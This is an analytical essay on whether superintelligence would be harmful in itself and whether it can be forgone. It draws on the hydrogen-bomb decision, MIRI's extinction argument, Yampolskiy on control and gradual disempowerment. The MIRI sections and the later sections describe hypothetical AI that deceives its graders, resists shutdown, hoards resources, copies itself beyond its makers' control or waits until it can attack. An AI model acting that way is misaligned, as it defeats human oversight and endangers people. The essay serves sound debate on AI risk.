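# Whether advanced AI would be harmful in itself, and what that means for building or forgoing it

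## Two separate questions: is it good, and can it be avoided?

People disagree about two questions concerning advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One is whether the world would be better or worse with machines that match or far surpass human intelligence. The other is whether governments and companies, alone or together, could prevent such machines from being built. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and many other researchers signed a public statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded to it as the experts' shared view. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that the experts disagreed about whether human-level AI would help or harm humanity and, less visibly, about whether AI would transform the world at all.

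A technology can be judged harmful and still be built, as the hydrogen bomb was. In October 1949, weeks after news of the first Soviet atomic bomb, a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government on whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, a weapon with hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing atomic bombs. No member would endorse a high-priority programme, and all of them hoped the world could avoid the weapon (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Three months later President Harry Truman ordered the work to continue. The United States tested its first device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed less than a year later (Nuclear Museum, *Hydrogen Bomb*, 2014).

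The physicist Edward Teller was the hydrogen bomb's leading champion. Fermi thought the bomb was evil, but he still concluded, reluctantly, that America had to develop it if the Soviets did (Galison and Bernstein, 1989, *In Any Light*). Those two views don't contradict each other. The six members who signed the committee's majority opinion doubted that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. They were wrong by about six years, but that mistake has no bearing on whether they were right about the bomb itself.

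Medicine supplies the opposite case, in which useful things go undeveloped. US regulators approved the diabetes drug metformin in 1995, and cheap generic copies arrived in 2002. Cancer specialists then began to gather tentative evidence that it might treat or prevent tumours. According to Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Markets for Innovation*, no company would pay for the trial that could settle the matter, because after a successful trial any doctor could prescribe the generic and the company would earn nothing back. Metformin may prove useless against cancer, but Budish and colleagues estimate that 200 to 800 new uses are missing for the same reason across the roughly 2,000 drugs approved since 1962. They value the loss at $100–400 billion a year. Companies also drop whole drugs on similar grounds, without anyone having to think the drugs harmful. Roin (2009), in *Unpatentable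 Drugs and the Standards of Patentability*, found that companies screen candidates at least three times before clinical trials and often abandon promising ones whose patents look weak.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Much of the fear and hope about advanced AI concerns superintelligence. A machine with the abilities of a competent accountant or programmer would change the economy, but it might not be able to outwit everyone who tried to switch it off.

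Ordinary usage is looser. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures progress towards it from 0 to 100 per cent, using the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "AGI" for systems that can automate most human tasks, and "superintelligence" for anything from AI that surpasses the brightest humans in every field to AI that surpasses all of humanity combined.

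The looseness matters because some people now say that AGI is here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made much the same claim. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither offered a definition or a test. A test would not have ended the argument, because Astra's score on one depended heavily on the setup. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules and goals the player must work out, it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. If Huang and Brockman are right, it is too late to prevent AGI, and only superintelligence might still be avoided.

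### What "harmful" can mean

The strongest claim is that advanced AI is harmful in itself, meaning harmful no matter who builds it or how carefully. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises this possibility by attributing the danger to the nature of general intelligence rather than to faulty engineering. If that is correct, giving an AI the right goals does not settle whether to build it. The essay does not call for a ban, but it puts the burden on those who want to build AGI to show that the risks are manageable.

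A narrower claim is that AI is harmful if companies build it with present methods or at their present pace. The usual worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims other than those its makers or users intend. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine", which holds at its core that researchers are not on track to know how to control superintelligence by the time they build it. A slower schedule or a better method could in principle resolve that problem. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim. In a podcast interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he likened permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, which no amount of extra time would make possible. Both positions warn of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but only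 Yampolskiy's is a claim that superintelligence is harmful in itself.

The most limited claim is that AI does harm only through bad use, when the machine does what its operator wants and the operator wants something terrible. Under what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", whoever first builds superintelligence keeps control of it and can easily disarm every rival. The bad-use claim puts little blame on the technology, but the damage could still be unlimited. A perfectly obedient machine could bring about a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, which would count as an existential catastrophe.

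One way to tell what worries someone about AI is to ask whether they would still expect harm if its builders and users were all competent, patient and well-meaning. If they would, they think the technology is harmful in itself, whereas someone whose worry would disappear only if the builders slowed down or changed their methods is worried about how companies build AI today.

### Better or worse than what?

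None of these claims yet says whether AI is bad on balance. That depends on its net value, or how much better or worse we should expect the world to be with the technology than without it:

net value = expected value of the world with the technology − expected value of the baseline

The baseline is what would happen if nobody built the technology, including the deaths and risks in that future. It can change the answer. Suppose that building superintelligence carried a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity this century. That would be a terrible gamble if humanity faced no such danger otherwise. But if war and engineered disease carried a one-in-five chance without superintelligence, and superintelligence would remove that danger, building it would halve the overall risk. These numbers are invented, but anyone who calls AI good or bad on balance has assumed some like them.

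The hydrogen-bomb committee's majority also used a baseline. It argued that America could respond to a Soviet hydrogen-bomb attack about as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had, so the new bomb would add little security relative to its dangers. But a baseline can itself include many deaths. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because long delays between inventing cancer drugs and selling them discouraged research.

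Views differ on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, in this case those already alive. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, even if our choice decides whether they exist. People who argue about AI seldom say which view they hold. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that speakers left 42.5 per cent of their premises about what is desirable unstated, compared with fewer than one in ten of their factual premises. On existential risk, the guests seemed to disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, and hardly about values. I would be a little wary of that result if the analysts had to reconstruct so many of the values themselves.

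Forgoing a technology means deciding not to build it, either for good ("never") or until some stated condition holds ("not yet"). If only one actor abstains ("not by us"), everyone else remains free to build it, so the fair comparison is with a world in which somebody else does. In 1949 the committee's majority wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", but its next sentence opposed demonstrating one "until the present climate of world opinion changes", which is closer to "not yet". Other members wanted to make America's promise conditional on the Soviet response. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) instead set a condition for stopping the work, which would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

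### What "inevitable" can mean

In the full sense of the word, a technology is inevitable if someone will build it no matter what any one actor, or all actors together, would prefer. In practice, people use the word for three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

People who call advanced AI inevitable sometimes mean that it will exist eventually. Fisher and Severini trace the first published claim of this kind to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 was more certain that a technological "singularity" would come than of how it would come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later claimed, more modestly, that such a transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) denies that AGI is even possible. But even if Vinge was right, a government could learn very little about this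 decade from his prediction, because, as the essay *On Inevitability* (2026) observes, almost anything will happen given the whole future of humanity.

People who call a technology inevitable sometimes mean that it will arrive soon. *On Inevitability* suggests attaching a number of years to the word, so that a "10-inevitable" technology is one that must arrive within ten years. The number is useful because people may be able to delay a technology they can't prevent. Teller told Fermi in 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, preventing it was "out of our powers", but in the same letter he acknowledged that they could delay it by some years. A delay of a few years may be just what someone wants if they need time to negotiate a treaty or find a safer design.

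People who say advanced AI can't be avoided sometimes mean that no single actor can stop it. Several actors might still be able to stop it together, which is why states sign treaties. Only a stronger doctrine, such as the strong form of technological determinism, rules that out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes this form as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. On that view, agreement between states would make no difference.

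People easily confuse these claims in public debate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes William Dally of Nvidia telling senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", since anyone could send software anywhere at the press of a button. His point is fair for software that already exists, but other witnesses spoke of future AI as equally unstoppable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause development were unfeasible. A program can't be copied until someone has written it, so the ease of copying existing models does not show that anyone must train new ones.

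### Two inferences that fail

A forecast that advanced AI is coming contains no judgement of value, so it can't by itself show that advanced AI is good. Few people make that inference outright, but *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a softer version in essays by company leaders, which present AGI as the natural next step of human progress and so make opposition look like a refusal to see what is right. This reading is somewhat harsh on OpenAI's Sam Altman, who lists "human will" among the things that pave the way, since people can withhold their will. A related mistake is to argue that we may as well build superintelligence now because it will come one day. *On Inevitability* compares this to reasoning that I might as well die today because I will die someday.

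The fact that a technology is bad also doesn't show that it can be stopped. David Lilienthal, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged the government not to build the hydrogen bomb, but by the end of January 1950 he had come to think that stopping it was impossible, according to the Nuclear Museum. He may have been wrong about that, but his low opinion of the bomb was not evidence that it could be stopped. Whether anyone can stop a technology depends on who can build it, what they stand to gain, and whether others can detect and deter them.

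Answering one question doesn't settle the other, but the two affect each other in practice. People who think a technology would be disastrous have a reason to organise against it, and people who think it unstoppable have a reason to build it first, a competitive pressure that Fisher and Severini also describe. So believing that a technology is inevitable can make it more likely to be built.

Four views dominate the debate. Some people think superintelligence would be harmful no matter who built it. Some think even an AI that did exactly as it was told would do great harm. Others think more people would die if we forgo superintelligence than if we build it. The fourth view, which is compatible with any of the other three, is that someone will build it whether or not it is good. People disagree about whose interests count, what surveys and current AI systems show, and whether societies have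 ever given up a powerful technology. What a government, company or researcher should do depends both on whether superintelligence would be good and on whether it can be avoided.

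## The view that it would be harmful whoever built it

The best-known opponents of building superintelligence are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean "anyone" literally. They argue that a cautious government would fail as surely as a reckless company, because neither would know how to give a superintelligence the aims it intended. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay written independently of the book, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

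The prediction rests on four claims. Training shapes an AI system's behavior but doesn't determine its aims. Almost any aim gives a capable system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A system far more capable than humans would win a conflict with them. And nobody could correct the first failure. If all four claims hold no matter how people build AI, superintelligence is harmful in itself. If one of them holds only for today's methods, better methods might remove the danger.

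### Training and aims

Developers build a modern AI system by writing a learning algorithm, rather than writing the system itself line by line. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs score well in training. Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, compares this to designing the principle of evolution, because engineers understand the process but not the complicated networks it produces.

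Training can reward only what a system does. Suppose two networks give honest answers throughout training, one because it aims at honesty and the other because it aims at the approval of whoever is grading it. They get identical scores, so the developers can't tell from the scores which network they have. The difference would show only later, when the approval-seeking network could win approval more easily by deceiving people.

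MIRI illustrates the problem with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of an organism's genes, but humans did not end up wanting to leave copies of their genes. They ended up with other desires, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. MIRI calls the task of getting a chosen goal into a system "inner alignment", and the task of choosing a goal that is safe to pursue "outer alignment". Stories about carelessly worded wishes are about outer alignment, but MIRI thinks developers still face the earlier problem of not being able to get a chosen goal into a system at all.

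Philosophers call the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim the orthogonality thesis. It conflicts with some people's expectation that a very intelligent machine would notice that its aims were cruel or pointless and change them. In *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person could make cubes with great ingenuity without caring about them. Another mind could be just as ingenious and make cubes for their own sake. It might know which actions were moral, and pass any ethics exam, without that knowledge affecting what it did.

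If the orthogonality thesis is true, it is true of minds built by any method. But it concerns only which minds are possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that it leaves open how hard it would be to build a mind with a particular aim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI defend this modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other in practice. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* similarly distinguishes aims that are logically possible from aims that real training and competition would produce. It argues that these pressures would favour the pursuit of intelligence itself, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee safety for humans.

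The claim that a superintelligence would probably have the wrong aims therefore depends on the evidence about training, and the comparison with evolution is only moderately good evidence. Developers can test a system, look for the ways it goes wrong and train it again, whereas natural selection could not foresee junk food or inspect a brain. MIRI accepts that developers' methods are much less random than natural selection, but says they still work on behaviour and can't confirm what lies behind it. It also expects that there are, in principle, ways to build AI without these defects, so by its own account the first of its four claims is about present methods.

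### Why the wrong aims would lead to conflict

The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them and does not relent, though it has no feelings about winning. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long and difficult projects must have something like this persistence, because the world keeps disrupting plans. If such a system aims to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense that a wall is. So is anyone who tries to switch the system off or change its aim, since either would make the ball less likely to reach the top. The system would also have reason to acquire money, computers and influence, which help with almost any project. It could resist shutdown and seek these resources without fearing death or loving power.

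The reasoning applies to anything that plans well and keeps pursuing an outcome, whether or not it is a neural network. But it holds only if the aim is large enough to make extra power worth the trouble. A system that checks one mathematical proof and then stops would gain little by taking over a power station. MIRI answers that companies are deliberately building systems to pursue long-term objectives, because customers will pay for them. That is a good reason to expect commercial AI to be persistent, but it doesn't show that every possible superintelligence must be.

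Even a persistent superintelligence might leave humans alone, since sparing one planet would take almost none of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares put a version of this objection into a dialogue between two birds that think every nest should contain a prime number of stones. One bird suggests that rich, star-faring aliens would surely spare a tiny fraction of their wealth for correct nests. The other replies that the aliens don't care about nests at all, and that if they wanted new interests they would choose different ones. This reply works for aliens whose history has nothing in common with the birds'. It is less convincing for an AI that learned from an enormous amount of human writing and was rewarded for helping people. Such an AI might well acquire some concern for people, even if not the concern its makers intended.

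Amadori and colleagues report that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon expect it to be impossible to control unless researchers solve the alignment problem first. These experts include many heads of AI companies, who differ from the pessimists mainly in thinking that someone will solve it in time. A misaligned system might copy itself onto computers that its makers don't control, make itself too useful to switch off, or persuade people to give it more freedom. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument that is otherwise critical of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, agrees that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish to keep humans alive could probably kill everyone. A review in Lawfare treats this as less certain, and says Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled who would win a conflict between humans and such a system.

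A large enough difference in ability would decide the conflict, whatever method had produced it, but it is harder to say how large the difference would be when the conflict began. MIRI expects it to be very large, because computers have rarely stopped at the human level once they reached it. The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human in three days, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Go may be a poor guide, though. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one participant objected that AI took years to go from competent to superhuman at chess, and that nothing so sudden had happened in mathematics, programming or essay writing. If general ability also improves gradually, humans facing a hostile superintelligence might have other AI systems on their side that are nearly as capable.

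### Why the first failure might be the last

Engineers usually learn from disasters. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, contrasts NASA, which understood every component and so could work out what to fix after a failure, with AI companies, which lack that understanding. When an AI system does something that nobody wanted, its developers train it until the behaviour becomes rare, often without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad and never identified mercury as the poison.

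With superintelligence, there might also be nobody left to investigate. Yudkowsky argued in an earlier essay for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that people who get superhuman AI wrong on the first try can't learn from the mistake, because they are dead. MIRI uses the term "first critical try" for the moment when a system first becomes powerful enough to defeat humanity. Developers can experiment freely on weaker systems, but at some point they must trust a stronger one that they could not test under the same conditions.

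*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects to the idea of a single fatal threshold. The book likens AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward and the top one explodes. According to the review, experience with AI so far doesn't support that picture, and the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft without mentioning the reactors that ran safely and the spacecraft that came home. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of the argument answered that gradual progress would not help, and compared the problem to a city raising a dragon. Whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up, its keepers must judge from its behaviour while it is small what it will do once it can burn the city down.

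That is true, but it doesn't show that they will judge wrongly. As another participant pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody tested it there. The outcome depends on whether the new conditions differ in a way that matters. The same discussion quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, from some years earlier. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something about it from experiments and failures beforehand.

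The worst case is a system that behaves well only because it is still too weak to win against people. It would seem safe until the day it attacked, so years of good behaviour are poor evidence of how it will act later, though they are quite good evidence for a system that isn't waiting for a chance to attack. Developers therefore need to know why a system behaves well, and they can't learn that from training scores.

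Time would help with that, because researchers could study AI at roughly human level and put it to work on the problem. One participant in the discussion estimated that three years with such systems, before anything clearly superintelligent, would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. The dragon's inventor was unconvinced, arguing that researchers would still miss some of the changes between the systems that people can safely test and the ones they can't. If there were 24 such changes, and researchers saw 12 in weaker systems and anticipated 6 more, the other 6 would still surprise them. These numbers are only illustrative, and some surprises would be harmless.

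Any method of building superintelligence involves a first critical try. That try is less likely to fail if its builders understand what they have built, and their understanding can improve. Of the four claims, only the one about aims is clearly about present methods, but the argument needs it. A superintelligence without the wrong aims would have much less reason to fight anyone, and the first try would be much less likely to end in disaster.

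### The best-known opponents want it built eventually

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should eventually build superintelligence, although the title of their book could suggest they believe nobody ever should. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that humanity should build it "someday", after taking the time to understand it far better. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they say that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about AI as quickly as possible before deciding that it would not automatically have good aims.

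They also don't object to a future that belongs partly to machines. They say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values quite unlike ours. They fear that a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and would probably have no interest in filling the universe with conscious beings. Soares imagines one that burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

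They also don't think a ban could or should last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* predicts that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to create AI, or that someone would get round the ban. Holding technology at its present level indefinitely would probably require draconian control over what people think and do, and they would consider it a poor choice even if it didn't. They would use the delay, perhaps several decades, to make humans more intelligent through biotechnology, so that much cleverer researchers might manage the first critical try.

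Less sympathetic readers have noticed the same thing. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* quotes a footnote in the book which says that Earth-originating life, including superhuman machines, should one day "fill the stars with fun and wonder". Truthdig's much more hostile *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* complains that the book reads as if nobody should ever build superintelligence, although its authors do not oppose building it. Other prominent opponents of superintelligence also attach conditions to their opposition. In a 2025 debate on the podcast Doom Debates, the physicist Max Tegmark argued for a ban that would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

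The best-known opponents hold that superintelligence built with present methods would be harmful whoever built it, but not that it is harmful in itself. They want to forgo it until a demanding condition is met. Children born with enhanced intelligence would need about twenty years to grow up and train as researchers. For a government deciding what to allow this decade, a delay that long is much the same as a permanent ban. The difference matters greatly to researchers, because their work on better methods could end the delay.

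### Can we expect to solve the control problem?

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar disagrees with Nick Bostrom that the world should put off human-level AI until someone solves the "control problem" of keeping a superintelligence from acting against human interests. Agar accepts that nobody has solved it, and that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of wiping out humanity. But he denies that progress in AI is likely to produce one with that goal.

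Agar starts by distinguishing unsolved problems that we can reasonably expect to solve from those that we can't. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Engineers couldn't yet build a battery that would last for 600, but it was reasonable to expect one, because batteries kept improving and engineers knew roughly what to work on. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect a time machine that could bring back a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous. Agar thinks the control problem is like the battery problem. He expects its solution to come from AI research itself, so delaying the research would delay the solution.

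He expects machines to learn to act in the world gradually, and to be clumsy at first. Suppose an AI system for studying cancer somehow forms the goal of giving people cancer. To succeed, it would have to know a great deal about people as well as tumours. A clumsy system would start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and someone would notice. Its makers could then correct it as parents correct a child, but they could also rewrite its program. Machines would go through many rounds of correction before they became skilful, and a community of well-behaved systems would keep the occasional bad one in check.

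Some of this has dated. Agar's example of an advanced AI was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and had no ability to plan a trip. Companies now build AI specifically to plan and carry out long tasks. His description of programmers rewriting "offending lines of code" doesn't fit neural networks either, because no line contains the goal. Developers have to retrain the system and hope that they have changed its aims as well as its behaviour.

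The comparison with batteries has a deeper weakness. If a battery runs out after 500 kilometres and strands a driver, its maker can measure the shortfall and try again. Researchers can measure how well they control current systems, but not how well the same techniques would work on a system much more capable than they are. Agar's argument is strongest if abilities grow slowly and failures stay visible, but a system that had learned to hide its aims would weaken it most.

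Like Agar, Yudkowsky and Soares think that people could solve the problem; otherwise they would not want superintelligence built one day. They disagree with him about whether the solution will arrive before superintelligence does. Agar expects a solution eventually, but even if he is right, it could come too late. He also points out a problem with Bostrom's case for delay. If a superintelligence could get round any safeguard that less intelligent people devised, waiting would not help, and the only sensible response would be to give up AI altogether.

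### Yampolskiy: no one could control it, even in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, who likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, holds something close to the view that advanced AI would be harmful whoever built it. Part of the difficulty is that people have less control over a machine the more it protects them from their own mistakes. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) illustrates this with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. A car that obeyed literally would stop in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible one would wait until it could pull over safely. One that understood its passenger better might guess that they needed a toilet and drive to the next rest stop. One that had taken full charge might decide that its passenger needed exercise and drive to a gym without waiting for an order.

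Yampolskiy, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, also thinks the chance of getting a safe system by luck on the first attempt is "infinitely small". But this does not count against careful design.

The word "permanent" suggests a more general argument. Suppose that the chance of losing control of a superintelligence is *p* in any one year. The chance of keeping control for *n* years is then:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

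If *p* is one in a thousand, people have about a 37 per cent chance of keeping control for a thousand years, and the chance falls towards zero as *n* grows. On these assumptions, anyone who needs control to last forever will eventually lose it, however careful they are.

The conclusion depends on *p* staying the same. If the yearly risk began at one in a thousand and halved every century as people got better at control, their chance of never losing control would be about 82 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that a small risk every year doesn't make disaster certain. Yampolskiy would need to explain why the risk can't keep falling. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a comparable law about control.

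The nearest thing to a proof of this view is Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no general procedure can examine every possible program and say correctly whether it will ever do some particular thing, such as harm someone. But engineers don't have to judge every possible program. They can choose one they are able to analyse, and programmers have already proved that some small operating-system kernels do exactly what their specifications require. Scaling this up would be enormously difficult, though not necessarily impossible. A superintelligence might be too complicated for any proof, and nobody has a specification of "harmless" that covers the whole world.

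Another reply would work even if Yampolskiy were right about control. An AI that nobody controls is dangerous only if its aims are bad. According to the orthogonality thesis, great intelligence can go with almost any aim, which must include good ones. If designers could give a superintelligence aims that people would endorse on reflection, they would not need to overrule it. Yampolskiy's own warning, as Amadori and colleagues quote it, concerns systems that nobody has "purposefully built to respect our values". People would have to get the machine's aims right beforehand, and then trust it without being able to correct it. Still, a proof that humans can't control a superintelligence would not by itself prove that superintelligence is harmful.

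### Is general intelligence itself the danger?

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* makes a broader argument, which would apply even to a superintelligence with exactly the aims its makers intended. David Klotz of Stuttgart Media University argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be good for the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted for more than 450 million years, and cyanobacteria for around 3 billion, without anything like it. *Homo sapiens* has lasted for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself.

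Klotz finds further evidence in mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of all species died out. Being small, eating a varied diet, and burrowing or living in water each improved an animal's chances of survival. Researchers have not found that intelligence helped, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz also cites a 2016 study which found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction today because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have fewer of them.

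Klotz's main argument is what he calls the existential risk paradox. General intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of the species that uses it. The abilities that produced modern physics also produced nuclear weapons, and genetic engineering may create diseases as well as cure them. Humans took some 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only about 10,000 more to develop the atomic bomb. He suspects that any generally intelligent species would follow a similar course, and that artificial minds might follow it much faster. Even a well-meaning superintelligence could change the world in ways it failed to predict.

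The comparison with horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria is weaker than it looks, because each is a large group that has contained many species, most of them now extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so humans have not done unusually badly so far. Klotz acknowledges that we notice the unintelligent lineages that survived and overlook the many that did not, and he calls the evolutionary evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

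Evolution is also an unreliable guide to machines that people design. A large brain makes a mammal vulnerable because it has to grow inside a mother and then needs years of care, neither of which applies to a computer. The danger of nuclear war came from rivalry between states as well as from intelligence, and designers would not have to reproduce that rivalry. Agar similarly argues that thinking in animals evolved to serve action, whereas people built the computers he knew as tools and supplied the purposes themselves.

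Klotz answers that nobody can yet say which features of general intelligence are useful and which are dangerous, so the hope of separating them is "optimism rather than argument". That is a fair reply to anyone who is sure they can be separated, but the same ignorance makes it hard to rule out. MIRI's argument is a more serious obstacle for the designers, because it implies that a machine would protect itself and compete for resources as means to its ends, even if nobody had copied those tendencies from animals. But that danger comes from a machine having the wrong aims, and Klotz needs to identify a danger that would remain even if the aims were right.

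Klotz thinks the most compelling objection to his view is that intelligence could prevent extinctions. He replies that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can save itself, and that humans have invented ways to destroy themselves faster than they have learned to prevent it. The second point is hard to dispute for the twentieth century. The first has been slightly weaker since 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. Klotz judges success over hundreds of millions of years, and in that time large asteroids will almost certainly strike the Earth again unless someone deflects them, which horseshoe crabs cannot do.

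## Whether an AI that did as it was told would still do harm

Suppose researchers solve misalignment, so that every advanced AI system does what its makers and users intend. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would then not apply, because it depends on a machine having the wrong aims. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats solving misalignment as only "Phase 1". In Phase 2, people would have to keep control of the future while living among machines that were better than them at almost everything, and by a growing margin.

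Obedient machines could still do harm in at least four ways. Companies and governments might stop needing people and so stop serving them. A few people might use the machines to rule everyone else. People might find that they had nothing worthwhile left to do or decide. And the machines might suffer. Any of these harms that would occur however wisely people built and governed AI would be inherent in the technology, although the benefits might still outweigh it.

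### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well mainly because they can't run without them. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also do so without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People find it hard to see how much this unintended influence matters, because nobody has ever lived without it.

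In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to workers for more than a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages, and because the customers earn wages too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. AI might take over those too. Most people would then lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

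This could happen without any executive wanting it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. The change could also begin before machines could do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, which might win on speed even if their work reflected human values less well. Students would have less reason to learn a skill that a machine might soon perform, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would encourage companies to automate sooner. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them.

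People could also grow richer while losing influence. Their total income, from work and from what they own, is:

people's income = people's share of output × total output

If total output grew twentyfold while people's share of it fell from 100 per cent to 10, their income would double, but nine-tenths of the economy would serve some other purpose. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until some people could no longer afford necessities.

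If machines were obedient, owning them would probably protect people with plenty of capital for quite a long time, though it would do little for anyone without capital. The profits would go to the owners, and AI advisers could invest for anyone with savings. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners would stay in control, because machines would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. The owners might then be like the British King, in whose name officials still collect taxes, although he doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. But English kings knew they were losing power, because it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

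Culture has depended on people too. Some ideas, like recipes and currencies, spread because they are useful, and others by exploiting human weaknesses. Even a harmful ideology has needed living followers, so one that destroyed every community that adopted it would die out. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, an ideology could flourish without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little damage and spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that anyone is losing control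 of culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) nevertheless treats culture as where disempowerment begins, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state.

States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations of autocracy. A government that taxed the profits of machines, and used machines as officials, police and soldiers, would have much less reason to keep its citizens educated or content.

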